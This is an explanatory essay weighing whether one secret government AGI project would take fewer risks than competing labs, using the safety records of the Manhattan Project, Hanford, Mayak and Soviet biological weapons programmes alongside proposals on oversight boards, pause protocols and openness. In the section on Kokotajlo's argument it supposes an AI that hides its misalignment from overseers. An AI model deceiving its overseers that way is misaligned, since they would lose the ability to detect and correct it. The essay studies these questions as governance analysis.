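# What the safety records of secret state weapons programmes say about centralizing AGI development

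## The secret programmes and the question they are used to answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it, and some people want a government to replace that competition with one project under its own control. Much of the argument about this idea concerns safety, specifically whether one secret government project would take more or fewer dangerous risks than competing companies. Nobody has yet run such a project for AGI, so supporters and critics both argue from older ones: the American effort to build the atomic bomb, the plutonium plants that supplied the American and Soviet arsenals, and the Soviet biological weapons programme. All of these were secret state programmes, meaning large government weapons efforts whose work, risks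 and accidents stayed hidden from the public and most of the legislature.

How much such cases show about AGI development is disputed. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) calls the bomb something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one and their projects went differently. He also warns that AI is not a weapon and that the world is not on the brink of total war. He says the history is more like another traveller's account of a nearby country than a map.

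### The 2024 proposal

The comparison moved from specialist debate into official policy advice in November 2024. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations and marked ten as especially important. The first of the ten was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

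The recommendation came with two concrete actions, neither of which concerns safety or inspection. Congress would authorise the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

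People who favour a single project on safety grounds usually hope that it would end racing, meaning cutting time or care from a project for fear that a rival will finish first. The Commission, by contrast, wanted a national programme in order to race. In an interview about the idea, Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, about loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human intentions and cannot be stopped. Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" which the country would have to confront.

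He also said that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry. That is true of the Manhattan Project, for which the chemical company DuPont built and first operated the plutonium plant at Hanford. But DuPont worked to a schedule and a purpose that the Army set, and was not competing with another American firm to finish a bomb. A government could sign contracts with five AI companies and leave them racing each other, or use the contracts to combine them into one effort, and the Commission's text leaves both options open.

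The Manhattan Project has become a stock comparison in Washington, sometimes for quite different undertakings. The November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order aimed to use AI to speed up scientific research, which a government can do without taking charge of AGI development.

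### What centralization means

Centralization means bringing a country's or an alliance's most advanced AI development into one project under government control, regardless of who owns the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several ways a government could centralize AGI development: nationalizing existing developers, building a new project itself, or forming a public-private partnership. The team regards a US national project as extremely dangerous and does not endorse it, but studies how one might arise, since other people advocate it. The paper leaves open whether such a project would contain one AI effort or several distinct ones. The Manhattan Project ran more than one effort in parallel; Ord recounts that it developed both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb and finished the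 first of each within three days of the other.

A government might also leave a company in private hands but allow only that company to train the most advanced models. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a legal route to something close to this in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government used those powers to claim most of the available computing capacity, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, but the companies would still belong to their shareholders. She notes that it is contested whether the government could use the Act this way without Congress or the courts.

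*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter programme. In that programme, allied states helped pay for the F-35 aircraft and received access to technology, subcontracts and deliveries according to their tier of membership. The paper ranks an allied project first for safety, a national one second and a private one last. This ranking is the author's judgement, and the record of a weapons programme that actually ran can help to check it.

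Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that many forms of government involvement fall short of centralization. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a continuum from compulsory reporting and testing, to government permission for some training runs and releases, to classified development work, to seizure. In June 2026 an American executive order created a voluntary process for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to give the government access to a model 30 days before release. The order rejected licensing. It gave officials influence over the labs, which continued to compete with one another.

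Forethought suggests one hybrid, in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models near the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Development would be centralized at the point where new capabilities appear and competitive everywhere else. Unlike Hanford, the project would also have many outside users. Centralization therefore doesn't have to mean secrecy, and findings about secret programmes apply to single government projects only to the extent that those projects would be secret.

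### The programmes

**The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission.** The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. According to Ord, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, and at its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, insisted on compartmentalization, which meant that each worker received only the information needed for their own task. Some of the project's physicists had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1947 the project's plants and laboratories passed to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC operated under self-regulation, meaning that it both made the material for American nuclear weapons and judged whether its own plants were making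 it safely. Congress voted in 1974 to break up the AEC, largely because it both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power.

The Army chose **Hanford**, a site on the Columbia River in Washington State, in 1943, and its first reactor started in September 1944. Hanford made the plutonium for the first nuclear test and for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and later most of the plutonium in the American Cold War arsenal. In its early years it also released large amounts of radioactive iodine over the farms and towns downwind.

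Mayak, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford, stood near Kyshtym in the southern Urals, beside a closed city that did not appear on public maps. Lavrentiy Beria, the former chief of the secret police, supervised the atomic programme, and prisoners built much of the plant. Its first reactor started in June 1948 and produced the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949. Mayak's managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa River for years, and in 1957 a waste tank exploded.

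In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military base where the Soviet army produced anthrax, and killed dozens of people downwind. The base was on the southern side of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals that had more than a million inhabitants at the time.

The Soviet government set up **Biopreparat** in the early 1970s, shortly after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Officially, Biopreparat made vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes, which had tens of thousands of employees, secretly developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons.

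Writers often confuse the Sverdlovsk plant with Biopreparat, but the plant belonged to the Ministry of Defence. The mistake is easy to make because the ministry was Biopreparat's main customer, a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan took on anthrax production after the leak, and one of the best-known accounts of the leak comes from Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official. The distinction matters for the argument about AGI because the leak is evidence about how an army ran and concealed a dangerous plant, while Biopreparat's history is more relevant to how states misread their rivals.

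The table compares the programmes. Its inspection column covers outside review, meaning safety checks by people who do not answer to the project's managers.

| Programme | Years | Sponsor | Supposed rival | Who could inspect it | Main accident or danger | Year the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army | Nazi Germany | No outside body; a few leaders of Congress knew it existed | Feared ignition of the atmosphere | 1945 for the project; 1959 for a widely read account of the fear |
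| Hanford | Production 1944–1987 | US Army, then the AEC and its successors | Nazi Germany, then the Soviet Union | The sponsor's own staff and advisers | Releases of radioactive iodine, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s | 1986 |
| Mayak | Weapons plutonium from 1948 to about 1990 | Soviet atomic ministry and its predecessor | United States | Atomic and security officials | Waste dumping in the Techa from 1949; tank explosion in 1957 | 1976 abroad; 1989 by official admission |
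| Sverdlovsk anthrax plant | From the late 1940s; leak in 1979 | Soviet Ministry of Defence | United States | Military and security officials | Escape of anthrax spores | 1980 abroad, as an allegation; 1992 by official admission |
| Biopreparat | Early 1970s to 1992 | Soviet government, mainly for the Ministry of Defence | United States | No outsider before 1991 | Covert work on plague, anthrax and smallpox weapons | 1992–1993 |

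The disclosure lag is the time between an accident or known danger and the public learning of it. For the Mayak explosion, it was 19 years to the first public account, by the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev, and 32 years to the Soviet government's admission. For people living near Hanford, it was about four decades, even in a democracy with a free press. Managers did not volunteer the information in any of these cases. American officials released Hanford's records under pressure from local citizens and journalists, and the Soviet admissions came when the state was opening up or had already collapsed.

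### What the plants made, and what escaped

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. In a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons. Some of these neutrons keep the reaction going, and others are absorbed by uranium-238 atoms, which become neptunium and then, over the following days, plutonium-239, which can power a bomb. A tonne of fuel from the early Hanford reactors held only a few hundred grams of plutonium, so workers dissolved the spent fuel in acid and extracted the plutonium chemically. This was far easier than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, because the two are chemically identical. Ord puts the cost of that separation at about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

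The chemistry leaves behind nearly everything else in the fuel as liquid waste. Fragments of split uranium atoms stay in the acid along with the process chemicals. Many of these fragments are intensely radioactive, and some remain dangerous for centuries. The most concentrated waste also generates heat, so a plant has to store it in tanks and often cool them for years. Hanford and Mayak both poured weaker waste into the ground or a river, which cost much less up front.

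Iodine-131, one of the radioactive fragments, escapes by a different path, as a gas released when the fuel dissolves. It settles on grass that cows eat, and it concentrates in the thyroid glands of people who drink the milk, especially children. Half of it decays every eight days, so fuel that has stood for 30 days still holds about 7 per cent of its original iodine-131, while after 90 days less than a two-thousandth remains. For few other dangers in these programmes can the effect of hurrying be calculated so directly. A plant manager could protect the neighbours just by waiting, but this meant delivering the plutonium later.

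A biological weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory, which is why Biopreparat's cover story worked. Workers grow a microbe in large tanks, concentrate it, and often dry it into a powder fine enough to be breathed deep into the lungs. Vaccine makers normally weaken or kill the microbe, but weapons makers keep it alive and lethal, so everyone living nearby depends on the filters between the drying machinery and the outside air. An escape of smallpox could spread beyond the people first exposed because it passes from person to person, which anthrax almost never does.

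### Three meanings of "safety"

People who discuss the "safety" of these programmes have very different kinds of harm in mind. Often they mean harm to workers and neighbours, such as the children who drank milk downwind of Hanford. Sometimes they mean a risk to the whole world. The clearest example is the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and a less extreme one is the escape of a contagious, engineered disease. Sometimes they mean the harm done when a government uses a weapon as intended, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

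Only harm to workers and neighbours and risk to the whole world bear on the question here, since both depend on how carefully a project handles something that could go wrong. The use of a finished weapon depends on who commands it and for what ends, and a plant's accident record is little evidence of either. AGI raises that problem as well. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to succeed would become a de facto world government.

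The record is also lopsided, with decades of measured releases and documented illness among workers and neighbours but very few cases in which anyone feared for the whole world. Loss of control over AI would be a global danger, so reasoning from Hanford or Mayak to AGI means applying evidence about local harm to a kind of risk for which there is little evidence. That inference is unsafe because the people in charge can escape local harm but not a global disaster. At Hanford, the heaviest doses of radioactive iodine fell on farm families to the east, not on the plant's managers, whereas igniting the atmosphere would have killed the physicists responsible along with everyone else.

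## The case for a single government AGI project

People who want a single AGI project mostly worry about a global danger that the people in charge could not escape. Such a danger ought to make every developer careful. Supporters think competition overrides that motive, because a company that slows down on its own falls behind and barely reduces the danger if its rivals carry on. A single project would have no domestic rivals.

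### Time, command and secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and doesn't believe a start-up could handle it. He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also calls it the only sane option.

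His safety argument is largely about time. Suppose tests of a new model give ambiguous results, and its developers want three months to investigate. A lab with close competitors can't safely take the three months unless the others stop too. A merged project could decide by itself to "spend some of our lead" on caution. Haydn Belfield, who proposed the allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that companies answer to shareholders, can run out of cash, and don't have to pay for all the harm they might cause. He expects a state to take more of that harm into account. Hanford is an awkward precedent for this expectation, since the state that ran it left people living nearby to bear the harm for decades.

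Merging the American labs would still leave foreign competitors. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), say Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leading labs. If they are right, a three-month delay would use up much of the lead. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the difficulty with an example in which officials are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead, but he doesn't say what they should do. Belfield proposes bringing in the allies. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold key positions in the supply of advanced chips, so a joint project could have a longer lead and less reason to hurry.

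Someone also has to be able to order AGI development to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon, and he objects to "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He notes that democratic governments already control armies that could seize power, and he credits the courts, the constitution and officers' refusal to obey illegal orders with keeping those armies in check. By contrast, he says, the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. He probably had in mind OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week. This is a good argument about who should be able to order a stop, but it doesn't show that a president who feared China would do so.

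His remaining argument concerns theft. A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. If a foreign state steals the weights, its caution matters as much as the original developer's. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft alone is nearly enough to justify a government project. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2024 he judged that no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top two levels are meant to stop hostile states. Reaching those levels could require intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. Belfield doubts that companies would do this unless the government required it of all of them, because it would drive away staff and slow research. Some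 of the vetting might also be illegal discrimination if a company did it without a government mandate.

### Legitimacy and public ownership

Other supporters of government control worry less about accidents than about who would hold power. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a government-led project if AI would improve itself so fast that the first project to build AGI could dominate everyone else. They reason that a private AGI would by default obey the company's chief executive, or its board and largest shareholders, and that company rules were not designed to govern political power.

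They also prefer several democracies to one, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The arrangement would be temporary, like the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat, and the members would have to renegotiate it after a set number of years. MacAskill and Hadshar offer these as considerations in favour, not as an overall case. They also note, on the other side, that a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more force and can take it over, while a national project has no such authority above it.

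Their subject is concentration of power, a catastrophe in which a small group gains lasting, unchecked control through AI. Accident records are less relevant to that than to Aschenbrenner's claim that a government would develop AGI more carefully.

Public ownership became a mainstream topic in the United States in 2026, and President Trump said that the government might take shares in AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. They would split each company into a research body, something like a national laboratory answerable to Congress, and data centres run like a public water or electricity utility. Public labs could share their science instead of training rival models at ever larger scales.

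That resembles the argument against racing, but Schneier and Sanders want something very different from Aschenbrenner's project. They want open and transparent models, and they call the pursuit of AGI "fanciful and anti-social". Their plan also lets private labs survive, so it isn't centralization. Open national laboratories are a better historical comparison for it than Hanford.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), is closer to Aschenbrenner in treating AI as a weapon of mass destruction, and he doesn't want it in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent and kept working at the company. Ackerman complains that the public can't see into the labs and so can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors.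 Public ownership would help with that only if the public could see into the government's project. Under the security that Aschenbrenner wants, outsiders would probably see less than they do now.

### Fewer gambles

Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, gave a more abstract argument in a comment on Forethought's comparison of one project with several. Scher compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn of good and bad AI systems. If one bad system can cause a catastrophe that the good ones can't prevent, the world should build as few as possible.

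The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a given project causes a catastrophe, and suppose that *n* projects fail independently of one another. Each avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The total risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five companies each carry a 2 per cent risk, the chance that all five succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is 9.6 per cent. A single government project would be safer only if its own risk were below 9.6 per cent, which means it could be more than four times as dangerous as any one company and still be safer than the five together.

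The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but the assumption that companies fail independently matters whatever the figure. AI companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and run similar tests. If they all share one hidden flaw, they will fail or succeed together, and five companies then carry no more risk than one. In that case the government project has to be safer than a single company, which is much harder than being safer than five combined.

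| Assumption about the five companies | Total risk, which one project would have to beat |
|---|---|
| 2% each, fully independent | 9.6% |
| 2% each, about half of it from a shared cause | 5.9% |
| 2% each, fully correlated | 2% |
| 4% each because of racing, fully independent | 18.5% |

The last row covers an effect that Scher treats separately from the number of draws. Racing makes each draw more likely to be bad, because hurried developers do worse safety work. If racing doubled each company's risk, a single project could be quite dangerous and still be less risky than the racing companies combined.

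In the formula, though, risk depends on the number of gambles, and a single organisation can take many. A government project that trained ten models in a row, each with an independent 1 per cent risk, would also reach 9.6 per cent. Scher imagines a project that inspects each system closely, uses the good ones for safety research, and doesn't train another until it is confident. The benefit comes from that restraint, so merging five labs into one that trains models just as often would gain much less.

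Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, replied that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible lab might find a way to make AI safe and share it, or produce evidence of danger that persuades everyone else to slow down. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He thinks this holds for the next few years but could reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. Scher doubts that companies would give valuable discoveries to competitors, and thinks that an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, would gain little from a three-month head start over a dangerous one. They disagree mostly about whether defence can keep up with attack.

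Scher applies the same arithmetic to theft. Suppose a spy agency has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into one central project. If it has to divide its effort among three companies, its chance against each might fall to 33 per cent, but its chance of breaking into at least one is 70 per cent. Scher acknowledges that these figures are made up.

This arithmetic doesn't establish how risky the single project itself would be, so the history of secret state programmes matters. If secrecy and self-regulation made those programmes much more dangerous than they needed to be, a secret AGI project could lose the whole advantage of taking fewer gambles. The case for one project is stronger if the programmes handled their worst dangers well.

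### What careful supporters would change

No careful advocate of a single project proposes to copy the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner points out that its leaders hid it from Congress and even from the vice president. He would not repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AGI project. He also admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent", and thinks hardly anyone has worked on how to organise one.

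Hastings-Woodhouse has since proposed priorities for a government project, without taking a position on whether to centralize. She announces four but sets out only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI smarter than humans, stay willing to give up rapid development if the evidence turns bad, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives. The willingness to give up rapid development is hard to build into a crash programme. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany, the rival that had prompted it, surrendered in May 1945.

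She then describes seven safety features. She links some of them to past failures herself, and others obviously match failures in the secret weapons programmes.

**Information escalation** is meant to get warnings to the people in charge. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list of dangerous ones. Urgent reports would travel on a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Hastings-Woodhouse draws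 on aviation, where, after several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew to speak up. Compartmentalization makes escalation harder, because a worker who knows only one task may not recognise a danger.

**Pause protocols** are meant to stop managers from continuing when they know of a danger. At Hanford, managers could have let the fuel stand longer before dissolving it, but nobody independent of the sponsor could insist on it. In the proposed AGI project, any member of staff could halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and more senior staff would have to approve a longer one. The president could also order a halt. Before each major step, such as using a new model inside the project, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured,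 evidence-based argument that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause, and relies on senior approval to limit the damage.

**Board oversight** is meant to prevent the kind of self-regulation the AEC practised. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid a training run or the use of a model, and the riskiest approvals would need a supermajority. The Manhattan Project's nearest equivalent, the Interim Committee of 1945, only gave advice, and the four physicists who advised the committee weren't full members. A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects American nuclear weapons plants. Congress created it in 1988, more than 40 years after Hanford began work. That board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject.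 Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to bind the project.

**Audit and risk monitoring** would add two more groups to the project. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step, but would have no say in whether to go ahead, so that a wish to continue wouldn't bias its estimate. In the Manhattan Project, the physicists who judged whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were also helping to build one.

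The **geopolitics division** would track rival countries. It would be strictly separate from the people building AGI, because they could gain from exaggerating a rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The division would also write detailed plans for crises, including theft of the model weights, a threat of war and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

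A **verification project** would develop ways for countries to check that others were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built Biopreparat despite the treaty. AI is harder to inspect than nuclear plants in one respect. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but a computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre to show whether it was permitted. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building the checks into the chips. The work could be done outside the secret core of the government AGI project, which would let other countries take part, as the Soviet Union did in a joint test of nuclear monitoring methods in 1988.

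The **automated research plan** would limit how far AI systems could speed up the project's own research. The weapons programmes had no counterpart to it, because bombs could not do weapons research. If AI systems made the work 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard cap on the speed-up.

She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that obeyed these rules would probably have to pause, which would delay AGI. She thinks the project should accept the delay. The commissioners behind the 2024 proposal wanted to race, and a government that set out to build their version of the project would have strong reasons to weaken the board or leave it out.

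### Centralizing only the first stage

Another safeguard is to limit the central project's role. Forethought suggests a hybrid in which the project would handle only safety testing and pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Private companies would do the rest. If the law also barred the project from selling anything, it could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on political lobbying.

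At Hanford and Mayak the state was both the producer and the only customer. Under the hybrid, companies with reputations to protect would have their own engineers examine the models and could complain in public about faults. But they would receive models somewhat behind the project's best, and only after the project had trained and tested them. The project might also use its newest systems for its own research. If the catastrophe that supporters fear began during training or inside the project, the outside companies could not detect it.

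## The case that secret state projects take worse risks

If a catastrophe could begin inside a government project before any outside company saw the model, safety would depend on the people inside noticing the danger and being willing to stop. Critics of secret projects think that too few people would be able to notice it, and that those few would have strong reasons to carry on.

### A few dozen judges

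Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasting, makes this argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects the first developer of AGI to hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. He guessed that developers were already announcing frontier capabilities three to nine months after achieving them, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to want a longer delay. They would fear that an announcement would provoke a public backlash, make competitors race harder, or lead the government to shut the project down.

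Secrecy of this kind limits who can check the system. Kokotajlo thinks only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest AIs were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. In one of his examples, researchers propose retraining a system so that humans can monitor its high-level thoughts. The retraining would take a lot of time and money and make the system less capable. It might not work, and the system is probably fine without it, so a hurried group would likely reject the proposal.

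More experts might improve the decision, but each could leak, so the White House would probably admit very few. Kokotajlo recalls the physicists who checked whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He expects equally serious disputes inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

The White House might not act as a check on the developers. Kokotajlo argues that even developers with the worst intentions would want to tell the president early, because if they did not and an employee then reported a danger, the White House might shut the project down. But a president who had already agreed to hide the project from China would see the employee as a traitor. The White House could then help to suppress or discredit the warning, and probably no other part of the government could stop a project that the president supported.

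He most fears a misaligned AI that its overseers believe is aligned. Developers can find and fix many alignment failures, but an AI might try to stop people from noticing that something is wrong. Once such an AI was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to their systems, one such failure could be catastrophic.

This is an argument against secrecy, whoever owns the project. Kokotajlo's description fits a private company that shares its secrets with a few officials, but not a government project that publishes its safety case.

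Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because news of progress would start a race that the least careful developer might win. He now thinks competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway. He also says he underrated the danger of concentrated power. He had wanted good people to reach AGI first, but now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

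He no longer treats openness as all or nothing, either. Under his proposals, a developer would keep its model weights secret but publish the test scores of its best internal systems. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using, and publish a safety case that its own employees could criticise in public. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, and says he isn't confident in the argument as a whole.

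His reassurance about foreign spies doesn't apply to American competitors, which have no intelligence service to tell them what another lab has built. They could learn from published results which research to copy. A single project would have no domestic competitors to copy it, so openness might have fewer downsides under centralization than it does now.

### Hiding the bomb from Congress

Kokotajlo says that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and that officials hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Both claims are roughly right.

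In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to approve a full programme to build the bomb, at an estimated cost of $400 million. Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Other letters show that he also doubted whether any such committee could understand that the bomb was more than science fiction, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011).

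Officials first paid for the Manhattan Project with discretionary funds and money from general Army accounts. By 1944 they needed new appropriations, so they had to approach the leaders of Congress. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, names three members of the House and four senators who learned the secret, and calls it a myth that Congress played no role. General Groves recalled that the House leaders heard about the project's costs, schedule and scientific background, and approved it without reservation. Speaker Sam Rayburn learned in advance where the money would appear in each bill, and the three House leaders helped hide the project by telling a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question the spending.

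Congress approved $800 million this way in 1944, under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, searched the floor debates and found no real discussion of what the bill contained. The leaders responsible for overseeing the spending had helped conceal it, much as Kokotajlo expects a future president to do.

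The project's purpose was easier to hide than its size. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that 120,000 people worked on the project and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of great waste. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. His department had also refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated the defence programme, visit "the installation at Pasco, Washington" (Hanford).

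Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off, and told Patterson he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he didn't know what the project was himself, and recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled that he and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, spent, he thought, a whole afternoon on Engel's threat to denounce the waste in a speech. Engel eventually got a tour of Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee.

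Engel was looking for waste, and nothing in Patterson's memorandum suggests that Engel or Truman's committee worried about safety. A wartime visit to Hanford might have uncovered expensive housing and nothing about radiation. But Congress could hardly ask about dangers when it didn't know what the plants made.

Secrecy also hid large changes in the project. The final cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how a bomb meant to deter Germany became one that officials assumed they would use on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy, and they never seriously considered an attempt by scientists in Chicago to reopen the question.

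Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, and was still certain years later that Stalin had known nothing about it. But Gordin, in *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, writes that evidence from the Soviet archives shows Stalin "knew quite a lot". The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other agents had been supplying information, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes a KGB officer who said that Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected a trick to draw the Soviet Union into huge, useless spending. Stalin therefore knew far more than the ordinary member of Congress, but his information came from reports that Beria distrusted, while the seven leaders had an official briefing.

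The project's managers didn't realise how badly their security had failed. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 internal history that concluded prompt action had stopped any substantial leak. Germany and Japan did stay ignorant, but Wellerstein thinks this was largely because they gathered so little intelligence in the United States.

### Why insiders miss danger

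Keeping overseers out doesn't by itself make a project dangerous. The argument that it does draws on research into organisational accidents, starting with the sociologist Charles Perrow's work after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019) summarises his theory that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that a major accident becomes almost inevitable, whatever safety measures people add. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

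Safety devices can make this worse, because they add more parts that can interact. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove on to the runway to stop them.

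Perrow's theory doesn't favour companies over governments, since a reactor is just as complex and tightly coupled under either owner. A private utility ran Three Mile Island. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan added an account of why organisations fail to learn. He used declassified archives to uncover close calls with American nuclear weapons, and found that political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from them.

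Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter about the spread of nuclear weapons, explains some of the causes. Large organisations rely on routines, and their members tend to look for information only where experience has taught them to look. Members can also fixate on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of the overall goal, and units protect their own power and autonomy. Sagan concludes that armed forces need strong civilian control with checks and balances. He treats the United States as a hard test of his view because its military already had more of that control than most.

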